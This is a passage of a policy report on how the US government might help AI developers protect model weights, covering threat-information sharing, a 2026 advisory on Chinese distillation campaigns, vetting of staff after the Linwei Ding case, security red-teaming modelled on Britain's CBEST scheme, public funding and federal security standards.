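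The future of the 2015 law is in doubt. Congress has let it lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and a temporary funding measure extended it only to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Business groups began a new campaign in November for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill, amid a stand-off that has lasted more than a year (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, is holding up a long renewal by insisting that it include a provision on speech, an issue that has little to do with AI (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Companies could still share information during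 a lapse, but their lawyers would have good reason to slow them down.

### The channels compared

Designation as critical infrastructure gives an industry a lead agency, whose job is to understand the industry, coordinate federal help and pass on information about threats. Sixteen sectors had this status in 2024, and AI was not one of them. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, urged the president to add AI and advanced computing, which Anthropic also favoured. The article's main concern was models that developers use internally and have not released. It warned that Chinese hackers who target those models could end up knowing more about them than American officials do. A lead agency would give officials a regular way to ask developers about them. But RAND's evidence on foreign intrusions suggests that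 designation alone has not kept capable states out of the sectors that have it.

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC) is a membership body, usually run by the industry, that collects warnings from its members and from government, analyses them and distributes them. For example, on 10 September 2026 WaterISAC, the water industry's centre, published *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which summarised for water utilities a warning about Chinese distillation that three federal agencies had published two days earlier. AI developers, the targets of the distillation, had no equivalent centre in June 2026, when CNAS was still describing one as a proposal. A bipartisan Senate working group led by Chuck Schumer had raised the idea in its 2024 roadmap. The Cipher Brief calls this an endorsement, but CSET more cautiously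 summarises the roadmap as saying that such a centre "may be appropriate". The Trump administration proposed one in its AI Action Plan of July 2025.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it does best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure sector | A lead agency and the whole industry | Sustained federal help, including classified briefings | Needs a presidential decision, and an agency with enough AI expertise |
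| Safe harbour | Companies and government | Lets companies admit problems early | Its legal terms are undecided |
| AI-specific ISAC | Many companies, with links to government | Sends routine alerts to a wide membership | Still a proposal in June 2026 |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | CISA and private companies | Joint planning and exercises | AI is only one of its subjects |
| NSA's AI Security Center | The NSA and the companies it works with | Draws on foreign intelligence | Much of what it knows is classified |
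| Frontier Model Forum | Leading developers | Fast exchange between competitors | Has no intelligence of its own, and some developers are missing |

The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA announced in 2021, has held exercises in which participants talk through an imagined attack on AI systems. CSET suggested that it also share threat intelligence with frontier developers. The NSA's AI Security Center has better access to intelligence, but the 2024 memorandum gave it the specific task of testing whether AI models could help with cyberattacks, which is different from warning developers about attacks against them.

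The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that had six member companies in 2025, by CSET's count. CSET thought the forum could save its members effort by acting as a single point of contact for the security agencies. CNAS wanted it to run a faster system for detecting distillation. Each company would turn suspicious prompts into hashes, which are short codes calculated from the text, and put them in a shared database. If several companies posted the same or similar codes, they would know they faced one campaign without showing each other any customer's words. An ordinary hash changes completely when a single letter changes, so the system would need a kind that gives similar codes to similar texts. The system would also need wider membership. CNAS noted that xAI, a leading American developer, did not belong to the forum.

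These bodies would do different jobs, and CNAS wanted the forum to work alongside an AI-ISAC. For protecting weights, the forum would be a safer place to share sensitive warnings, because only a few companies hold frontier weights and each warning would have few recipients. An AI-ISAC, with its wider membership, would matter more for suppliers, since an attacker may reach a developer through a software firm that a forum of developers would not admit.

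### A public warning in September 2026

In April 2026 the White House promised to tell American companies about foreign attempts to distil their models, according to MLex's *US government says foreign entities stealing AI, to coordinate defense with companies* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of what the companies were doing. They labelled the document TLP:CLEAR, which means anyone may share it.

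The agencies told developers that the Chinese companies had sent their questions through cloud services, firms that offer many models at once, and resellers known as "transfer stations", and had switched routes when a developer blocked them. The agencies advised developers to look for new accounts that immediately reach maximum usage, and for subscriptions whose usage is out of proportion to their number. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make the data less useful, and comparing activity across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers.

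Developers already knew some of this. CNAS reported in June that Anthropic had publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The agencies could add a view across several companies and a judgement about Beijing, neither of which a single developer could easily supply. But they were slow to publish it, since by their own account the campaigns had begun by late 2024. Private briefings may have come sooner.

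At least one detail looks wrong. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled American models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those two came out in August and September 2025. Either the dates or the list of models must be mistaken, and an outside reader can't tell which because the entry on DeepSeek doesn't explain how the agencies know.

Publishing intelligence also suits distillation better than theft. Developers had already publicly accused several of these companies, so the agencies revealed little by naming them. But if the agencies announced that a foreign service was inside a developer's network, the intruders would learn that they had been detected.

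### Can a warning be useful without its source?

The main objection to all these channels is that secrecy removes the details a company needs. CSET accepted that some intelligence would be too sensitive to share because it could expose sources or methods, but said agencies could still teach developers what they had learned from running facilities at various levels of security. A company trying to reach RAND's fourth or fifth security level needs that experience, which stays useful for years and doesn't reveal whom the agencies are spying on. But a company can't use it to find out which of its suppliers an attacker has just compromised.

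CNAS argued that the NSA could share its conclusions without revealing its sources. For example, a company can block an internet address without knowing how anyone found it. The NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center already works with defence contractors largely through unclassified information, and CNAS called it a "proven model", though it gave no figures for attacks prevented. But if an attacker has used an address only once and the target blocks it, the attacker may work out that it is being monitored, so agencies have reason to hold back their newest information. For information that agencies can't make safe to release, CNAS wanted government to sponsor clearances for a small number of security staff at the main developers and cloud companies.

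The Cipher Brief recommended the electricity industry's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program as a model for AI. Participating utilities send data about their network traffic to government-backed analysts, who compare it with classified intelligence and send back alerts without disclosing the intelligence itself. A developer might hesitate to hand over records that show who uses its models. It could start with data from its research network, which holds copies of the weights but doesn't have to handle customers' questions.

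## Should government help vet the people who can reach the weights?

Network alerts can expose an outside intruder, but they are much less useful against an employee with permission to use the weights, whose activity looks normal until they copy something. Developers therefore also need to vet people, checking their backgrounds and loyalties before they get access and again while they have it. The main proposals of 2023 and 2024 left this largely to the companies, and federal help with vetting became official policy only in 2026.

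### How an employee becomes a thief

A foreign intelligence service can pay, persuade or threaten someone who already has access, or threaten their family. It can also train an agent and help them get hired. RAND's 2024 study pointed out that many companies look for similar things in a candidate, so a service can train agents long before it chooses a target. Other employees copy files for their own purposes.

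RAND thought recruitment was easier than most people imagine, because recruiters can hide who they are. A recruiter might pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who finds the company too secretive, or tell one who worries that AI is advancing too fast that helping will slow it down. A bribe can be presented as a fee for testing a new product. Once the employee has copied one apparently harmless file, the recruiter can explain how serious that was and threaten to report them. A hiring check would probably have found nothing wrong with such an employee.

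RAND's examples come mostly from governments. Ana Montes spied for Cuba inside American intelligence for well over a decade. Robert Hanssen spied inside the FBI, and RAND quotes a description of him as the most damaging spy in the bureau's history. Both worked for agencies that vetted staff far more thoroughly than an ordinary company does, so even good vetting can miss people. RAND's only example of a candidate placed at a technology company is a Motorola engineer accused of sending confidential material to China. None of its examples of bribery, extortion or placement involves an AI developer.

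### The Linwei Ding case

The case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is well documented because it went to trial. Ding took more than two thousand pages about the computers that train and run Google's models, including the designs of its AI chips and network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The case did not concern model weights. He uploaded the pages to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). During that time he discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese company and began founding another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

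Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of stealing trade secrets (Tucker, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*, 2024). They later expanded the case, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*).

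The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

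Under the surviving verdict, Ding is an example of someone who copied files for his own business. Government vetting might not have helped much. Google hired him in 2019, three years before the thefts began, so a check then would have found little. A later check might have worked, since by early 2023 he was acting as chief executive of his own company while still working for Google. But an employer could have looked for that itself by asking about outside jobs and searching Chinese business records. An intelligence agency was more likely than an employer to notice his application to a government talent programme in Shanghai. But he applied in late 2023, months after moving the files out of Google's network, so a warning could at best have stopped him from downloading them to his own computer that December.

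### What an employer can check, and what only government can

An employer can confirm a candidate's identity, education and past jobs, search criminal records and sanctions lists, and ask about finances and foreign ties. It can also monitor what staff do on its systems and encourage them to report worrying behaviour. RAND cited a Department of Defense study of employees convicted of taking information out of their organisations, which found that other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of cases. This finding is a good reason to have a reporting scheme, though it also suggests that in most cases nobody noticed anything.

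Only government can search intelligence records for a candidate's name, send counterintelligence officers to interview staff, or grant a security clearance. Federal agencies could help in four ways that differ widely in cost.

| Form of help | What the agency does | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Briefings | Explains how foreign services approach staff and which teams interest them | Doesn't show whether a particular employee is a risk |
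| Name checks on request | Searches its records for people the developer names and reports any concern | Finds only people who already appear in the records |
| Clearances for a few security staff | Investigates them so that they can receive secret warnings | Leaves the researchers unchecked |
| Clearances for everyone with access | Investigates each person in depth and keeps checking | Normally excludes people who are not US citizens |

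Clearances have two uses that are easily confused. A company's security chief needs one to read classified intelligence, whereas a researcher would need one only if government made it a condition of working with the weights. In 2025, Anthropic asked for faster clearances for people in the AI industry. The purpose, according to Mitch and colleagues, was to exchange information securely. Anthropic was not asking government to vet its researchers.

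### Who asked for government vetting?

In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to run their own programmes against insider threats. RAND's 2024 study also left employers to check and monitor their staff, though it described counterintelligence support as desirable at the fourth security level. At the fifth, it called for counterintelligence support and physical protection for senior officials and staff who handle sensitive material, partly to make them harder to threaten or extort, but it did not ask any agency to provide these measures.

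President Biden's October 2024 memorandum came closer, because its fact sheet promised developers counterintelligence information, which amounts to briefings. None of these documents asked agencies to run name checks on developers' staff or give their researchers security clearances.

More explicit proposals came in 2025. Mitch and colleagues recommended that government help developers screen staff before hiring them and monitor them afterwards. They compared this to existing federal programmes that screen transport workers, many of whom work for private firms. That August, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for IFP, made personnel security one of five areas in a national effort to reach RAND's highest security level. The same month, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold went further in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calling for federal vetting,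 clearance and continuous security training for everyone working on the most dangerous models.

President Trump adopted the general idea of helping with vetting on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave defence, energy and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to develop partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting". That wording covers anything from a briefing to a full investigation, and it does not require agencies or companies to vet anyone. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum.

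Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* (2026) called for the NSA to help developers detect threats and for faster security clearances for a reserve of outside experts who could assist government in a crisis. But it did not propose that government vet the developers' own staff.

### Foreign-born researchers and the law

The American AI industry depends heavily on people from abroad. CSET found that in July 2023 roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, published in mid-2026. MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, found that 38 per cent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. Neither figure shows who can reach a developer's weights, which companies don't publish, and many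 people born abroad have since become citizens. But a rule that limited access to citizens would probably exclude a substantial part of some research teams.

Clearances are also slow. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) concluded that they took too long for government to rely on them when bringing in outside AI experts during a crisis. Even fast-track government hiring routinely took three to six months. A developer that had to wait that long for a new engineer to start would lose some candidates to faster employers.

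Employers that vet staff without government help also face legal limits. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars most employers from rejecting people because of their national origin, and immigration law restricts citizens-only hiring unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A developer that decided on its own to keep Chinese-born staff away from its weights would therefore risk a lawsuit. It would have a much better defence if it were following a federal clearance rule.

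California law also complicates vetting for frontier developers, most of which have their headquarters there. An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and offer the candidate a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see counterintelligence assessments of themselves. Just Security suggested that a federal agency could keep the sensitive material and send the developer only a recommendation about access.

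Name checks would solve the employer's problem, but an employee could lose a job over a file they can't read or correct. People who are refused a clearance can normally appeal, and name checks would need a similar process.

Federal vetting also creates files that are worth stealing. Applicants for clearances disclose their foreign contacts and other information that a blackmailer could use. The AI security talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* recounted how Chinese state hackers stole 22 million such records from the government's personnel office. New files on everyone who can reach frontier weights would give a foreign intelligence service a list of people to approach, along with their weaknesses.

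Just Security warned that treating every foreign national as a presumed risk would push researchers abroad, and noted that China actively recruits them. This is plausible, but Just Security gave no count of people who had left or turned down jobs because of vetting. The best recent illustration is a dispute over export controls. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after they had kept trusted staff from their work without identifying any spies.

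Just Security favoured judging people by their contacts and conduct. It cited arms-export rules that, for certain transfers, have organisations look for regular travel to particular countries, continuing contact with those countries' agents, or business ties there. It proposed stricter checks for people with more access. Most staff would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government watchlists. The few who could move raw weights would answer a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, using criteria from the security clearance system such as foreign influence and financial vulnerability.

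### Fewer people to vet

A developer can avoid much of this trouble by giving fewer people access to the weights. RAND's experts disagreed over whether the number had to be in the low tens. Even RAND's looser limits, at its third security level, allow no more than 170 people per developer: 100, 50 and 20 for three kinds of access.

Vetting fewer people is also fairer and more accurate. Suppose that one employee in a thousand works for a foreign intelligence service, and that a name check flags 80 per cent of such people and 2 per cent of everyone else. At a developer with 2,000 staff, the check would flag about 42 people, about 40 of them innocent. If the developer checked only the 50 people who could work directly with the weights, it would wrongly flag about one, and would have time to investigate that case carefully. These rates are hypothetical, but searches for something rare tend to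 produce mostly false alarms. Here, the people wrongly flagged would probably most often be those with family abroad.

Giving fewer people access does not remove the need for vetting, because a foreign intelligence service that knows only 20 people can copy the weights will concentrate on those 20. The engineers who maintain the access controls may also be able to reach the weights indirectly, so they need checking too. Restricting access to the weights would not have stopped Ding, who took documents about computer systems. But a short list of people with access makes name checks practical. An agency could check a few hundred people across the industry without requiring citizenship, which is much easier to justify on the present evidence than clearing every developer's research staff.

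## Should government test developers' defences and pay for better ones?

A developer that has vetted its staff and limited access to its weights still doesn't know whether its defences would stop a capable spy. One way to find out is to hire outside testers to attack those defences, as RAND's 2024 study advised. By 2025, other researchers wanted American intelligence agencies to carry out these tests, and public money to fund the security technology that developers lacked.

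### Two meanings of "red-teaming"

A red team is a group of people who test defences by acting as attackers. In AI policy, red-teaming usually means trying to make a model do something harmful, such as explain how to build a weapon. Security red-teaming means trying to steal the weights by attacking the company through its network, offices or staff. A model could pass every test of its behaviour even if its weights were badly protected.

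Most official documents of 2023 and 2024 used "red-teaming" only for tests of models. In the July 2023 commitments, companies agreed to red-team their models for misuse and national security risks, and made a separate promise about protecting weights. Executive Order 14110 defined AI red-teaming as a search for flaws in an AI system and required developers to report the results. The NTIA listed red-teaming results alongside model evaluations as information that would help officials monitor risk. The October 2024 memorandum likewise had the NSA test models, not the developers' networks.

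Two think-tank papers from 2024 called for security testing. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* proposed a government programme to attack the security features of AI chips. RAND wanted testers to attack all of a developer's defences, but expected the developer to hire them. The clearest requests for government to do that testing itself came in 2025.

### How Britain tests its banks

British financial regulators have run a comparable scheme, called CBEST, since 2014. Professional attackers try to break into the live systems of important financial firms, and the regulators oversee each test. The 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* divides a test into four phases.

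The regulator names the services that matter most, and the firm proposes the computer systems behind them. They agree what the attackers should try to do, such as steal or alter data. The firm then hires two accredited companies. One spends about ten weeks studying who might attack the firm and writing realistic scenarios, and the other spends about 14 weeks carrying them out. The firm then draws up a repair plan, and the regulator supervises the repairs. The process takes nine to 12 months on average.

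Only a small control group inside the firm knows about the test, so it also measures whether the staff who watch the network notice an intruder. The control group can halt the attack if it threatens to disrupt a service. The testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm of rigging the result, for instance by leaving weak systems out of the test or warning the defenders.

In a similar exercise at an AI developer, testers might try to copy a dummy file as large as the real weights. One team could start outside the company and another with an ordinary employee's login. The Bank of England has found simulated insiders especially useful, because firms may concentrate their defences at the edge of the network. At its fourth security level, RAND also wanted developers to look for gaps in the weights' isolation by placing software beside them that keeps trying to copy itself and contact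 the internet. After the repairs, the testers would need to try the same routes again, because a repair plan doesn't prove that the repairs work.

CBEST tests find many weaknesses. In one group of 13 tests, the attackers used 469 tactics successfully, or about 36 per test, according to Professional Security's *Bank of England on cyber defences*. The regulators say in the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* that the scheme strengthens the financial sector. But they run the scheme, and a count of successful attacks doesn't show whether the tests made banks safer. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reported that firms in the 2025 analysis still often fell short on configuration and cryptography. A commentator in Professional Security also objected that each test captures only one moment, and wanted firms to combine the tests with their own automated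 checks. That objection applies even more to AI developers, because they change their systems constantly.

### Could a hired team imitate a foreign intelligence service?

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, argued in an August 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress that commercial testers can't reproduce the techniques of advanced states. He wanted the NSA, the CIA and US Cyber Command to attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using physical break-ins, deception of staff and zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker).

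Hired testers have far fewer resources than the most capable attackers. The strongest class of attacker RAND describes can spend several years on a single operation, whereas a bank's testers get about 14 weeks. Testers also need permission, so they can't lawfully break into a chip supplier that hasn't agreed to take part, or tap an engineer's phone.

Government testers would face some of the same limits. They couldn't threaten an employee's family as part of an exercise, so even their tests would understate the danger from human intelligence operations. American law also bars the CIA from internal security functions, which would restrict its role inside an American company. But the agencies could add detailed knowledge of secret software flaws and of how foreign intelligence services work.

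How much government testing would help depends on how good the developer's defences already are. Thiergart (2025) informally estimated in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier developers were finishing RAND's second security level and moving towards the third. At that stage, a good commercial team would probably find more faults than the developer could quickly repair. Agency testers are scarce, so it makes more sense to send them where strong commercial teams have already failed to find faults.

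Nevo's quarterly schedule also looks demanding. If testing one bank takes nine months or more, running four exercises a year that simulate state attackers at each developer would require either much narrower tests or several teams working in parallel. Nevo does not estimate how many staff this would take.

Government could instead use the Energy Department's national laboratories, which have staff with security clearances and experience of protecting nuclear secrets, though they may know less about recruiting spies. Or it could accredit private teams that include former government hackers and let developers hire them, as British banks do. This would probably be quickest to set up. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum allows for joint testing with willing companies but doesn't specify who would carry out the test attacks or what they would target.

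AI may be narrowing the gap between hired teams and states. Thiergart noted that someone had used o3, an OpenAI model, to find a zero-day in the core of the Linux operating system. By 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues estimated in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling roughly every five months. Better models help a hired team find software flaws but do little to help it imitate a state that tampers with hardware in transit.

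### Why companies may not develop the missing technology

Tests can show a developer where it is weak, but some of the defences needed at RAND's two highest security levels don't exist yet. These include confidential computing that withstands physical attack, reliable limits on output, and a sealed device that runs a model without releasing its weights. Companies have different reasons to underfund each one.

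CNAS noted in January 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the features relevant to confidential computing. Chipmakers have a commercial reason to keep improving these features, since many potential buyers, such as banks and hospitals, also want to process private data safely on rented machines. But few ordinary customers expect a spy to open the chip in a laboratory, so chipmakers are most likely to neglect protection against physical tampering.

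Output limits need little new equipment, because a slow cable will do, but the right limit is not yet known. RAND gave only an example for its fourth level and asked for more research to set the figure. It warned that even a quarter of a model's weights might give a thief dangerous capabilities. Researchers could test this by removing parts of a model and measuring what still works. But a company that paid for these experiments would have to publish the results before anyone could base a common rule on them, and its rivals would then benefit without paying.

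The sealed device is the hardest of the three. RAND left many design questions open, such as how much freedom researchers should have to alter the model, how several devices could exchange weights safely, and how to stop a thief from reconstructing the weights from the device's answers. Only a few developers would need it. Suppose it costs $500 million to develop and five developers would each pay $60 million for it. No supplier would spend $500 million to earn $300 million, even if the device would spare the public $1 billion in expected harm.

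An Institute for Progress paper on special zones for building AI data centres calls developers' weak security a "clear market failure". Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting a hidden flaw in a model for use in wartime. The company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime, so it would have little financial reason to look for the flaw. He also points out that Google DeepMind promised only RAND's second security level in its published plan for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. These are good reasons to expect companies to underinvest, but they don't show how much companies already spend on each technology, which officials would need to know before setting a budget.

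### What CNAS asked government to fund in 2024

*Secure, Governable Chips*, which CNAS published on 8 January 2024, was mainly about enforcing export controls on AI chips, not preventing the theft of weights. It proposed that each chip contain a security module that would stop the chip working unless its software was up to date. Where necessary, the module would also require a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. The design therefore often had to resist the chip's own user, whereas a developer protecting its weights wants the chip to resist outsiders and disloyal staff. Both aims need hardware that stays secure when an attacker has physical access to it, so research on tamper-proof casings would serve both.

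CNAS expected chip companies to do most of the research. It proposed that the Commerce Department promise them better access to export markets, rather than public money, if they built the required features. The department might, for example, relax licensing for lower-risk customers in China. This is awkward for anyone mainly worried about Chinese espionage, because companies that made their chips more secure could then sell more of them to China.

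CNAS did want public funding for work that outside laboratories could do, such as designing the casings. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would coordinate it with other funders, including DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. CISA would set up security red-teaming and pay people who reported flaws, perhaps starting with a public prize for breaking the protections on existing chips. CNAS thought leading firms would need 18 months to four years to secure the hardware adequately.

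On 11 December 2024, CNAS (2024) asked more directly for public money. It recommended that government fund research on hardware security, both directly and through public-private partnerships, and involve bodies including DARPA and the National Semiconductor Technology Center. Both papers were about governing the use of chips, and neither set out a programme to protect model weights.

### The 2025 plan for a national sprint

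RAND had only outlined such a programme in 2024, when it called for a research agenda. Nevo developed this into a plan with named agencies in a 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress. Nevo wanted to make SL5, RAND's highest security level, available without requiring anyone to adopt it at once. If a model then became critical to national security, government or its developer could protect it quickly instead of starting years of research.

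The White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate the effort over two to three years. It would cover five areas.

| Area | Main actions | Agencies named |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Audit developers' code, rewrite insecure parts and prove mathematically that critical programs meet their specifications | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
| Hardware | Release government anti-tampering technology, fund secure AI hardware and trace components from factory to data centre | CISA or CAISI, the National Science Foundation, DARPA, the Bureau of Industry and Security |
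| Personnel | Screen staff, control access to weights and help employees who receive threats | CISA, CAISI, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency |
| Facilities | Study, prototype and build an SL5 data centre | CAISI and the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Commerce |
| Security operations | Attack AI systems' defences every quarter, and collect and share intelligence on threats | NSA, US Cyber Command, CIA and other intelligence agencies |

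To help turn hardware research into products, Nevo wanted publicly funded projects to reach at least level five of the standard nine-level scale of technological readiness, roughly the point at which a component works in realistic conditions. He also wanted agencies to release some of their own anti-tampering technology, though he acknowledged that they had previously withheld some of it as too sensitive.

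Most of the money would go to facilities. After a feasibility study, the Defense or Energy Department would pay for small pilot sites that could run models but not do their main training. Full-scale sites would follow if the pilots worked. Government would own them and run them with companies, much as it does the national laboratories. Nevo put construction at tens of billions of dollars but gave no total for the sprint and no dates for its stages. A full-scale data centre that had to wait for successful pilots would probably take longer than three years.

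Thiergart was pursuing a similar goal as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. She too set out a three-year timeline, and she asked for public funding and for red-teaming by intelligence agencies. But she warned that ordinary government methods, such as clearances and strict compartmentalisation, might not suit AI companies. She also left open whether a developer could serve customers from an SL5 system.

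By 2026 Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress were also recommending a smaller first step, in which government would build a prototype at RAND's fourth or fifth security level where a developer could move especially sensitive weights in an emergency. They cited RAND estimates of $37–50 million for a proof of concept and $277–345 million for a larger version, which is less than 2 per cent of the cost of a $20 billion construction programme.

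RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concludes that engineers can build such a facility today with proven technology. This is much more optimistic than the 2024 study, which called SL5 impossible at the time, but the task is narrower because the facility would only run models, with fixed software, few outside connections and tight limits on entry. RAND recommends it for national security work, emergencies and pilot projects, not for general use. It would also protect the weights only from the day they arrived, so moving them there would achieve little if a spy had already copied them during training.

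### Public money, company secrets and hidden flaws

Developers that spend billions of dollars on their models can afford a good deal of security, so a subsidy might only replace money they would have spent anyway. This objection is strongest against paying for one company's guards or routine tests. British banks hire their own CBEST testers, and AI developers could do the same. The objection is weaker against funding research that every developer can use, or a secure facility that government owns. Fist and colleagues propose something between these cases, which is to let CAISI contract directly with developers to support their security work. Government would have to decide what conditions to attach to those contracts.

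Companies also have reason to worry about what the testers will learn. Testers can target a dummy file instead of the real weights, but they may still learn valuable research ideas from internal code and messages. In CBEST, the firm removes personal information and technical details, such as system names and network addresses, before it sends reports to the regulator. This protection is only partial, because the regulator can still ask for the testers' draft and final documents. It would be weaker still if an agency carried out the attack, because its staff would already know the details.

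Hardware that agencies help to design raises a similar problem of trust. CNAS recalled the Clipper chip, an NSA encryption device that was meant to improve security but had a back door for government officials. Developers would want independent experts to check any device that the NSA had helped to design.

The hardest conflict concerns zero-days. An agency that finds one in common software can either keep it for spying or tell the maker, who can fix it for everyone. Keeping it is risky because it can be stolen. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND, and Microsoft said the attackers had used code stolen from the NSA. American agencies review such cases jointly and can decide to keep a flaw secret. Nevo's plan would require companies to quickly repair the critical weaknesses that testers found, but it would not require agencies to report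 zero-days to software makers. A developer might therefore learn that the testers had got in without learning how.

Testers can avoid much of this conflict by assuming that a zero-day has already worked. For example, the company gives them control of a server, and they see whether the next layer of defence stops them. RAND's rule that developers test each independent layer separately follows the same logic. Such a test would show the developer whether it could withstand an attack through an unknown flaw, without an agency revealing a real one. But the real flaw would remain in the software, where another state might find it, so government would still have to decide whether agencies must report the flaws they know of in developers' systems.

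## What would a federal standard for protecting weights contain?

Anyone testing a developer's defences needs to know how strong they should be. A technical standard could specify this by listing the protections a developer must have or by naming the attackers it must keep out. The United States had no such standard for model weights in 2023 or 2024, and still lacked one in mid-2026. It did have general security standards that cover part of what is needed, some official guidance on AI, and RAND's five security levels. Since 2025, NIST and several private groups have been trying to adapt these for AI developers.

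### How a voluntary standard gains force

NIST writes most federal security standards for unclassified systems. A 2014 law makes it responsible for setting minimum security requirements for federal computer systems, but these apply to national security systems only if the officials in charge of those systems agree. It publishes a draft, invites comments and revises the text before issuing a final version. On 27 July 2026, for example, it opened a 60-day comment period on Guo and Tomlinson's draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

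The finished standard is voluntary for private companies. It gains force when a law or regulation refers to it, when customers or insurers insist on it, or when government makes it a condition of its contracts. NIST's Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a set of practices for writing and maintaining software safely, gained force through government contracts. In 2021 an executive order told the White House budget office to set purchasing rules for secure software. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) says that software companies then invested heavily in meeting the SSDF to keep their federal contracts, though it gives no figures. The example shows why so many proposals begin with a voluntary standard, which officials can write before anyone has settled who must follow it.

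### The minimum that CNAS named in 2023

In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023), CNAS researchers Fist, Depp and Withers advised the White House science office that developers should "at the very least" follow basic standards such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework or ISO 27001. They also wanted government to require minimum cybersecurity standards from data centres capable of training frontier models. They thought regulators and outside evaluators should generally examine a model on the developer's premises, because each copy sent over the internet is another to guard.

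The Cybersecurity Framework groups security work under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Under each one it lists results to aim for, such as keeping stored data confidential, and leaves the method to the organisation. A developer that encrypts its weights and lets 500 employees decrypt them could therefore report that it had addressed confidentiality, as could one that lets 20 people use them in a guarded room.

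ISO 27001, an international standard, covers how a company manages security. The company assesses its risks, chooses controls to match, explains its choices and keeps reviewing them, and an outside auditor can certify that it does so. A certificate is good evidence that the company manages security methodically, but not that its controls would stop a foreign intelligence service from taking the weights, because the company itself decides which attackers to plan for.

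RAND made the same criticism of flexible frameworks in general. It warned that without a shared way of matching defences to attackers, organisations can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security requires, which matters most where a failure would harm other people.

But even a modest minimum standard might have changed some developers' behaviour. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own laptops, which RAND's second security level forbids.

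The general standards are also a poor fit for AI training in places. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared the most widely used ones with a data centre that a single company owns and uses only to train frontier models. Ordinary network security focuses on traffic entering and leaving the building. In a training cluster, most of the traffic runs between the chips inside, too fast for the usual monitoring tools, and the connections between chips have no points where it can be inspected.

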